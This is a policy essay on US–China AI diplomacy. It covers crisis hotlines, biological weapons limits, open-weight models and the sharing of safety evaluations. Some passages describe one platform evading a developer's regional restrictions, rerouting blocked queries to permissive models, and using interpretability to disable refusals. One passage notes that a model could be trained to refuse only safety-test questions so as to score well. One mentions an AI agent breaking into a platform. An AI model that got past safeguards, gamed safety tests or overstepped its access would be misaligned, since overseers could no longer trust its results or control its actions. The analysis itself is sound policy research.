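The mandatory rule needs a 69% chance that the rival will reciprocate to break even, while the tiered rule needs no trust. On these figures, the tiered rule is also better when both sides are honest, because the extra reports do more harm than good. That could change if reports about domestic accidents helped the other side prevent similar ones. If each were worth 6 instead of 2, the mandatory rule would gain 50 a year when both sides complied, but it would still need a 31% chance of reciprocation to break even.

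A compulsory tier will sometimes force a government to report an attack that the other side would never have traced. If the sender lost 5 on one warning in four and gained 4 on the rest, its average gain would still be 1.75. The compulsory tier should be narrow to keep such cases rare. It could cover any AI agent operating on the other country's networks outside its developer's control, with a deadline of perhaps four hours after the government finds out.

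A second, voluntary tier could cover attacks by criminals or terrorists, because a government may need to protect an investigation or a source. The agreement would not cover incidents that stay within one country or dangerous abilities that appear only in tests, though a government could still mention them.

The four-hour deadline would achieve little unless the United States changed its own law. The four hours start when the federal government learns of an incident, but an American company could currently comply with SB 53 by reporting the incident only to California, two weeks later.

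## What happened to earlier crisis lines

Even a well-designed AI channel would achieve little if the other government didn't respond. The United States has had crisis lines to Moscow since 1963 and to Beijing since 1998. Moscow generally answered. Beijing has signed several agreements to set up lines, but in a crisis it has usually answered late or refused to talk.

### The lines to Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes waited many hours for each other's messages. The United States proposed a direct link that December, the two governments signed an agreement the following June, and the hotline opened on 30 August 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The American end,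 in the Pentagon, had no telephone. The two governments chose text so that leaders would have time to read and think, and wouldn't depend on an interpreter working quickly.

Leaders rarely used the hotline. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 11 known episodes during the Cold War, starting with the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The true number may be higher, because neither government has published an official list. During that war, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. Kosygin started every exchange except one. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 people. As US forces rushed to the ship, Johnson assured Kosygin that they weren't moving against the Soviet fleet, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline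 aims to keep cool*. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt and told Johnson so.

Later agreements specified when one side had to contact the other. Under the 1971 accidents agreement, each government must immediately report an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement has no expiry date, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

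The 1972 US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement dealt with warships and aircraft that shadowed each other at dangerously close range. It set rules for keeping clear and required each side to broadcast a warning before any activity that might endanger ships or planes, usually three to five days ahead. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review incidents. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the aim was to let the navies settle mishaps before their leaders had to get involved.

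These agreements still left out some missile tests, such as Soviet tests that landed inside the Soviet Union. The 1988 launch agreement closed this gap by requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that opened the same year. Their staff work around the clock and contact each other every two hours to test the line, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Between 2011 and early 2023 the two countries also exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty.

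The lines lasted partly because neither side had to give up a weapon and because a launch notice protects the country that sends it, since an unannounced test could look like an attack. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's notices but said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned Washington about half an hour before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine, although it said the missile's shorter range meant it had no obligation to do so.

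### Calls to Beijing

In January 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. That April, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and they activated it in June. A defense telephone link followed in 2008, and the two militaries added video in 2015.

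To use the defense link, one government must first request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, as Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) explains. The cases below come from that article and from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), which examines why Beijing so often does not respond.

| Date | What happened | How Beijing responded |
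|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| March 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials talked about 24 hours later |
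| December 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing feared that Trump would start a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley got through on the defense link and reassured his counterpart |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, couldn't reach their counterparts |
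| February 2023 | An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon | The defense minister, Wei Fenghe, refused Austin's call |

Accounts of the silence in 2001 differ. Pacific Forum (2022) says China was silent for 24 hours rather than 12, perhaps because it counts different calls. It quotes an American diplomat in Beijing who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, a "Dr. Green" recalls that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. China blamed the American plane for the collision and demanded an apology, but it doesn't seem to have given a public reason for the delay.

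On 5 August 2022 China's foreign ministry cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations, citing Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which it said she had made despite China's strong opposition. Regular military contacts didn't resume until after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, 15 months later.

US defence secretary Lloyd Austin called within hours of the United States shooting down the balloon. China's defence ministry later said it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation, and accused it of violating international norms. That spring China also refused a meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs in Singapore. GZERO Media's *US and China nearly collide amid communication breakdown* suggests that the likely reason was American sanctions on China's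 new defence minister, Li Shangfu.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a crisis communication memorandum, which they are still working on. Officials discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but neither side appears to have announced a signing since. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, which would mean that Beijing isn't the only side that causes delays.

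The maritime consultations have fared better. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But Freeman and McFarland warn against reading much into such talks, because China has often negotiated about crisis lines after one crisis and then ignored them in the next.

### Why Beijing doesn't answer

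One explanation is that decisions in China need collective approval. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak for the country, and they risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to another government alone. David Sedney, who negotiated the defense link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff picked up test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. The delays of 12 and 24 hours also suggest that officials were waiting for instructions.

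But the Soviet Union had a collective leadership too. Its ruling Politburo probably approved most or all of Kosygin's messages in 1967. The process was sometimes slow. On the night of 5 June, the leaders appear to have settled on a message that Kosygin didn't send until about ten hours later. Yet on 10 June he and Johnson exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The Politburo was in session throughout the war, so it could answer quickly when it wanted to. Slow approval also can't explain why China gave a public reason for refusing Austin's call, or why it suspended talks for more than a year.

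Those cases are better evidence that Beijing uses silence as leverage. In 2022 China's foreign ministry listed the cancelled military talks among its countermeasures to Pelosi's visit. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2023 that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with the United States. Freeman and McFarland write that Chinese strategists see crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, chances that a reassuring phone call might waste. Leverage is a weaker explanation for 2009, when officials talked after a day and Beijing had little time to gain anything from silence.

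The third explanation is that Beijing thinks hotlines make risky American conduct safer, and therefore more common. It wants American ships and planes to stop operating near its coast, so it has little interest in making those operations safer. The phrase "seatbelts for speeders" in Freeman and McFarland's title refers to this argument. The evidence comes mostly from expert assessments of Chinese thinking, because records of the leaders' decisions aren't public.

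The cases partly support this explanation. The incidents of 2001, 2009 and 2016 all involved American military activity in or above the South China Sea. In 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack, they wanted to hear from Milley and took his call. The balloon case fits less well because the intruder was Chinese, though Beijing said it was a civilian craft and treated the shootdown as the offence.

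All three explanations are probably partly right. The need for approval best explains delays that last hours, and leverage best explains suspensions that last months. The 2020 call suggests that Beijing is more willing to talk when it needs information. This is mildly encouraging for AI incidents, since Chinese officials whose networks were under attack from American servers would have good reason to want an explanation.

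### What the working lines had in common

The lines that governments used in emergencies usually carried regular traffic. Operators have tested the Moscow hotline at least daily since 1963, and the risk reduction centers sent thousands of treaty notices. During the war in Syria, the American and Russian militaries used a line between their air operations centres up to ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites. Regular use isn't enough, however. Pacific Forum notes that the US–China defense link also carried regular calls, but only about routine matters. Such calls give officers little practice at discussing an emergency such as a collision.

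Crisis lines also work better when technical staff can send and receive messages without asking a minister each time. The officers on the Syria line had to keep aircraft apart, which they could do without agreeing about the war. On the Chinese defense link, the people who answered the phone couldn't discuss anything important.

The 1988 agreement makes notifications of missile tests automatic. Nobody has to decide whether a test is important enough to mention, so sending a notice doesn't look like a concession or a sign of alarm. A missing notice is also easy to spot, whereas the other side can't infer anything from silence on a line meant for rare emergencies. China and the United States agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities, but that agreement is not legally binding.

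The case for drills is weaker. The first message on the Moscow hotline, a sentence about a quick brown fox, tested every letter on the keyboard but didn't rehearse a crisis. The Arms Control Association reports that China and South Korea have used the lines between their navies and air forces only a handful of times, and never to practise for a crisis. Drills would probably have helped them, but the record doesn't prove it.

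These features may not be the only reason the American–Soviet lines worked. Washington and Moscow both feared a surprise nuclear attack, and they may have built good lines because they already wanted to talk. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, can't be as open as the United States about managing crises. Copying the American–Soviet arrangements might therefore achieve less between Washington and Beijing.

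### False alarms, spying and suspension

There is no well-documented case of either superpower using a crisis line to report an emergency that it knew to be false. The closest may be Kosygin's first hotline message, on 5 June 1967, which expressed a general wish for peace but proposed nothing specific. Simon and Simon think the Soviet leaders probably drafted it before the war began, to buy time for their Arab allies. Kosygin had inspected the hotline machine beforehand, and his message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. But Simon and Simon can't rule out that the Soviet leaders didn't know what was happening.

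Leaders have used the hotline to make threats. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message meant to keep up pressure on Moscow. A hostile government can make threats by other means, but threats sent over a line reserved for emergencies may be taken more seriously.

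No public case shows a government using one of these lines mainly to gather intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since such an effort might stay secret. The designers of the Moscow hotline chose a commercially available Norwegian encryption machine so that neither country had to reveal its own. On 10 June 1967 the KGB tried to find out how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened in the Six-Day War. It sent an officer to lunch with an American diplomat rather than using the hotline, and the crisis had passed by the time the two met.

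Governments have repeatedly suspended communication as punishment. The 2022 cancellations are one example, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists earlier suspensions during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996, after the Belgrade bombing and after the 2001 collision. North Korea stopped answering its lines to South Korea for almost two years from February 2016, after Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park. The United States has also cut military contacts to punish China, most notably after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989.

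Suspending contact punishes the other side only if it badly wants to talk. When American officials publicly plead with Beijing to pick up the phone, they may make cutting the line more useful to Beijing. Freeman and McFarland suggest quieter contacts, like the talks the two governments began in the 1950s, when they didn't recognise each other. Those meetings may have been little more than shouting matches, but they continued through several crises.

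### What an unanswered line is worth

Suppose a line costs the United States 1 unit to run between crises, and getting through promptly is worth 20. The United States gains 19 if Beijing answers and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it breaks even if Beijing answers 5% of the time. Americans got through in one of the seven cases in the table, or about 14%, so the line would be worth having. The real rate may be higher, because newspapers are less likely to report a successful call.

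But suppose American commanders put off protecting their forces while they wait for Beijing to call back, and that this raises the loss from silence by 10, to 11. The break-even chance of an answer then rises to 11/30, or about 37%. With only a 14% chance of an answer, the line would do more harm than good. Commanders can avoid this by taking the same precautions they would take without the line.

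A written message can help even if nobody replies. If a message that Beijing reads but doesn't answer is worth 5 to the United States and the line costs 1, the United States still gains 4, so it doesn't need to trust Beijing.

A warning has to reach the right people. Norway notified Russia weeks before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

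## Shared limits on the use of AI to make biological weapons

A crisis line helps once something has gone wrong, but that may be too late in a man-made epidemic, so the two governments have also discussed prevention. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

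People often confuse two kinds of agreement to limit the use of AI to make biological weapons. Under the first, each government would stop terrorists, criminals and lone individuals from using AI to make dangerous pathogens, which both governments have good reasons to do without any agreement. Under the second, each would promise not to use AI in its own biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1972 and secretly broke it for about twenty years.

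### Private attackers and state programmes

A group that released a contagious pathogen couldn't control where it went. Travellers could carry an outbreak from Chicago to Shanghai within days, and either country could be the first target. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says acting against such attackers doesn't require broad trust or any compromise on national interests. A government that makes its own AI models harder to misuse protects its own people first. Some of the benefit goes abroad, so each government may do less than it should, but neither loses by doing its share.

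State programmes are harder to restrain because outsiders can't easily recognise them. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose and has no fixed list of pathogens or technologies. This lets the treaty cover inventions nobody foresaw in 1972, including AI. But the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector who saw every room might still not know which its owners intended.

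Retaliation is also a poor deterrent. A government that caught its rival cheating would have to build weapons it may not want or find another punishment. Because detection is slow and the threatened response is weak, an agreement between states on biological weapons isn't self-enforcing.

### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, says the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. American officials had decided that the weapons were not militarily useful. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons.

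Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries began signing the convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

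At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme dated from the 1920s and had stagnated, and some defence ministry officials thought it pointless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas (2016) tries to explain the reversal in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted support for genetic engineering, where Soviet science lagged, and he could get it by stressing the military uses. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, wanted to save it.

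Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told his colleagues that Nixon had lied and that the Americans had moved their weapons work into companies and universities. Soviet officers may also have taken a 1970 article about "ethnic weapons" in an American army journal for American policy, because a Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such a thing without official approval. American counterintelligence also seems to have fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. The Soviet documents remain classified, and most of the evidence comes from scientists who weren't senior enough to know why their leaders decided as they did.

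Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories. Its scientists turned smallpox into a weapon at sites that were supposed to be developing vaccines, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The programme was more secret than even the nuclear programme and became the largest biological weapons programme any country has run, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

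In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory but couldn't prove it. Firmer evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in the autumn of 1992 (both dates from CISSM, 2019). That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had violated the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to denying it.

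No senior insider revealed the cheating until more than seventeen years after the treaty was signed. CISSM adds that nobody outside Russia knows whether the programme ever completely ended.

### Did the treaty hurt the countries that kept it?

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes AI agreements with China in general, uses this history as a warning. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it argues that the convention constrained the countries that complied while the Soviet Union built a huge arsenal under its cover.

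However, the United States gave up little by signing. Without the treaty, it would still have had no biological weapons, because it had renounced them more than two years earlier. The Soviet expansion would probably have gone ahead too, since the leadership approved it before the treaty existed. On the main point, then, Bd was about zero for the United States.

The treaty could also have hurt the United States less directly, by making it harder to resume making biological weapons after Sverdlovsk, when a president might have wanted to respond in kind. But any member can withdraw with three months' notice, and the United States stayed in even after Yeltsin's confession, which suggests that it saw little need for the weapons.

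A more serious possibility is that the convention made compliant countries complacent. R Street says they "never saw the defection coming", and a government that trusts a treaty may spend less on vaccines or assign its spies to other targets. If that happened, the convention did real harm. But it permits defensive research, so it didn't require countries to neglect their defenses, and Nixon's decision might have made Americans complacent without any treaty.

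It is also unclear how much of an advantage the Soviet Union gained. Like a secret automatic launch system, a secret biological weapon can't deter anyone. Zilinskas believes that when the leadership approved the expansion, even within the General Staff only a few people knew about the existing programme. The weapons might have killed enormous numbers of people in a world war, but there is little sign that they gave Moscow an advantage in peacetime.

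R Street's claim would fit a country that wanted biological weapons and gave them up because of the treaty, but R Street doesn't name one. The history is better evidence that one side's restraint may not reassure the other. The United States had stopped developing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union either didn't believe this or found it convenient not to.

In April 2021 the US State Department said it had concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. China publicly supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) marked the treaty's fiftieth anniversary by calling for closer cooperation on biosecurity. The convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, and a working group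 on strengthening the treaty was still drafting its report in October 2025. Members can adopt the result only by consensus, according to the mandate printed in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that if the United States seeks superiority in AI and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may start to doubt its intentions in biology as well. A joint statement that neither government will use AI to make biological weapons might ease those doubts slightly. The United States could sign it safely, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons and the country has none to give up. But it would be a mistake to limit American research on vaccines or detection in exchange, because the United States would then have given up useful defenses if China cheated.

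### What a limit on private misuse would require

An agreement about private attackers would need four kinds of safeguard. Each protects the country that adopts it to a different degree:

| Safeguard | What it involves | Protection if the other country does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | The developer checks whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and holds it back if so | Good against misuse of the country's own models, none against foreign ones |
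| Refusal and filtering | The model declines dangerous requests, and separate software blocks others | Partial, because attackers can switch to a foreign model |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA check what customers order and who they are | Good at home, whichever AI model the customer used, but foreign suppliers remain a gap |
| Protection of model weights | The developer stops thieves from copying the model's trained parameters | Good against theft, but no help if someone publishes a similar model |

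In a capability test, experts might question the model, or compare how well people do on a harmless task with and without its help. The result means little unless the developer has decided beforehand what score would stop a release. The World Internet Conference recommends setting such thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping a way to shut the system down. Developers also have to test models together with the biology software they might use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an association of AI companies, warns that a general AI agent combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that neither shows alone.

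Screening DNA orders is especially valuable because it does not depend on how AI models behave. Someone who gets dangerous advice from an unrestricted model may still need to buy genetic material. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the American non-profit NTI, calls for mandatory screening of both orders and customers. Neither organisation speaks for its government, but the statement suggests that experts on both sides could agree on the details. If only one country screens, it could refuse imports from companies that don't.

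None of these safeguards gives the other government a military advantage. If China promised all four and adopted none, the United States would still be safer for having adopted them, though by less than it had hoped.

### How well the safeguards work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of filtering. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude models for research that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

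In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked work on enhancing a virus. The researchers had reached Claude through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the platform's developer later rerouted sensitive questions to more permissive models. In another, the filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons, and they can't detect an expert's intent.

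Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked. Private and state misuse overlap in these cases, since several projects had state support. A limit on private misuse wouldn't stop a government laboratory, although checks on users might make it harder for the laboratory to use the other country's models. Anthropic chose these examples itself and has a commercial interest in appearing careful, but it reported failures that it could have withheld.

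The best public evidence on Chinese models comes from the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Publicly known tricks for getting around the model's refusals often made its answers less detailed.

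The comparison somewhat favours the American models. CAISI tested them with their companies' external filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, where any filters from Z.ai's online service would be missing. A careful attacker would also run the model this way, so the test is realistic. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

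China has plenty of documents on the subject. A national standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't binding, in September 2026. Earlier versions listed biological weapons among the risks and acknowledged that people could misuse open models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a more specific framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It has "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections, and "red lines", where further development or release may be limited. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names tests to measure this.

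Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested for some severe risks but hasn't published the results. Without published results, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company tests thoroughly or hardly at all.

Scientists from both countries have agreed on more than their governments have. In March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and endorsed five red lines for AI. One rules out systems that would make anyone much better at designing weapons of mass destruction or violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The scientists did not specify how large an improvement would be unacceptable. The red line covers both governments and private groups, but tests can only show what a model could do, not what a state laboratory is doing with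 it.

### When anyone can download the model

Refusals and filters do little once a model's weights are public, because users can remove these safeguards. If China publishes a model that can help make a pathogen, an attacker doesn't need to get past the safeguards on an American one. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for attackers looking for the least restrictive model in either country.

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The gap in biology may be different, but if it is similar, American safeguards provide about half a year to improve DNA screening and outbreak detection.

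Chinese developers may not need to match American research to close the gap. Some train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology, but it doesn't pass on the original model's safeguards. Others can therefore copy much of what a model can do even if its developer keeps the weights fully secure.

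Suppose AI misuse costs each country 10 a year if either releases a dangerous open model, and 2 if neither does. Holding such models back costs a country 3 in lost business. If both hold back, each gains 8 − 3 = 5. If only one does, it loses 3 and is no safer. This is a trust dilemma in which a country benefits from holding back only if the chance that the other will too is above 3/8. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a country that releases alone gains more than 5 in extra business from its rival's customers. If holding back costs China 9, it loses even when both comply, so it will refuse or sign insincerely.

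MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open and that Chinese companies rely on this openness to spread them at home and abroad. Beijing would see American pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold it back. The United States doesn't restrict open models either, and its 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value". Open models also help defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this summer, commercial American models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open model instead (Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*).

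A narrower rule would have a better chance. Each government could stop its companies from publishing the weights of any model that crosses an agreed threshold for biological risk, and leave all other open models alone. China would give up much less than under a general restriction. Beijing may already be considering a similar change, since *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts see a possible change in its rules.

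Breaking this rule would be easy to detect because models are published openly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without needing Z.ai's permission. After a violation, an American company that had held back a similar model could release it within days, so its commercial loss would be small. The danger to the public would remain, however, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. To prevent that, Chinese developers would have to test their models properly before publishing them, and American officials would have an interest in helping them do so.

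## Sharing safety tests without handing over capability

The Straits Times reported that Bessent hoped for an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" in November 2026. Such an exchange would mean telling Chinese developers how Americans test their own models.

Sharing safety tests carries a different risk from exchanging promises. If a government catches its rival breaking a promise, it can stop keeping its own. But it can't take back a testing method its rival has already read, even if it later catches the rival misusing it. Unless the two sides have agreed on how the method may be used, that misuse may not even break a rule.

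However, the sender gives away only what the receiver didn't already have, and much safety research is public. American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have also had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* An official can explain a published method without revealing anything new, so the risk comes from sharing what companies and governments have kept private.

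### From lists of risks to the inside of a model

The safest thing to share is a list of the dangers each side tests for, such as help with cyberattacks or attempts by a model to escape its operators' control. A dishonest receiver could copy the list into a policy document and ignore it. It might also notice a danger the Americans had missed. Neither would do much harm, since experts in both countries already publish such lists.

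Test procedures set out how long testers spend on a model, which tools they may use and what score would stop its release. A dishonest government could adopt a procedure on paper and cite it as proof of care. Sharing procedures is riskier when they include *elicitation*, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers need these techniques because a model that fails at a task in a clumsy test might still succeed for a skilled attacker, but the same techniques can improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks. Some developers now include that prompt in their models' standing instructions.

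Safety test results show what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. If the model is already on sale, a rival can learn much of this by using it. Results for an unreleased model could show the rival's researchers what to aim for and help its spies judge whether the model is worth stealing. The sender could reveal only whether the model stayed below an agreed threshold, but the other side's testers would learn little from that.

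Test questions are more dangerous to share, because a developer can train a model on them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to carry them out. Such a test might be a simulated network with planted flaws and a program that awards points for each break-in. A developer could let its model attempt the test thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that scored well. It could also train the model to refuse only the questions in a safety test, then publish a high score. Bucknall and colleagues note that early trials of secure testing environments suggest a way to use questions without revealing them.

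Some safeguards are riskier to share than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. RAND points out that this method can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as it can teach freedom and equality. But the method is so well known that explaining it would give nothing away. The details of an American company's filters are more sensitive, because a dishonest receiver could use them to get past the filters.

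Methods from *mechanistic interpretability* may be the riskiest to share. Researchers in this field trace how the calculations inside a model produce its answers, partly to gather evidence that the model is safe. RAND says their discoveries have in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. A dishonest receiver might also use these methods to find and disable whatever makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. Still, a few cases are weak grounds for excluding the whole field, and sharing an unpublished biology test with its marking guide could easily do more damage.

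### Which exchanges look safest

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety. Would it make the world's most advanced AI more capable? Would it help a rival catch up or pull ahead? Would it expose other sensitive information? Would it give a rival the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software? They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

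| Kind of work | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Other secrets exposed | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
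| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that protocols and verification research suit rivals best, but they don't rule out the other two. They didn't try to compare the benefits, so the table can't show which work is most worth doing. Protocols score well because they mostly record what both sides already know, which is also why they may not change much.

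RAND also prefers subjects such as frameworks for managing risk, how to define red lines, and lessons from running a safety institute. It thinks avoiding technical cooperation altogether may be safer. That seems a mistake because it would exclude research on verification, and stricter agreements will need verification methods that both sides trust. A rival might try to build in a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance, but Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

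The biggest disagreement is over biological and chemical weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* proposes that the two countries exchange the best ways to *red team* models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses) for these dangers. But Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations in these fields are among the most likely to leak specialist knowledge. The two sides could discuss how to choose testers, set thresholds and use harmless stand-in tasks, without revealing which steps of pathogen production a model gets right.

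### Safety in parallel

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each government makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and talks help both do so. The two sides would share ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. If the details were too sensitive, they could discuss general approaches instead. Talks would also reduce suspicion, he argues, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it is racing ahead without any.

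Sheehan thinks the United States would learn something too. China has spent four years building a system in which companies must register and test their models. Americans could study how it works without adopting the censorship it serves.

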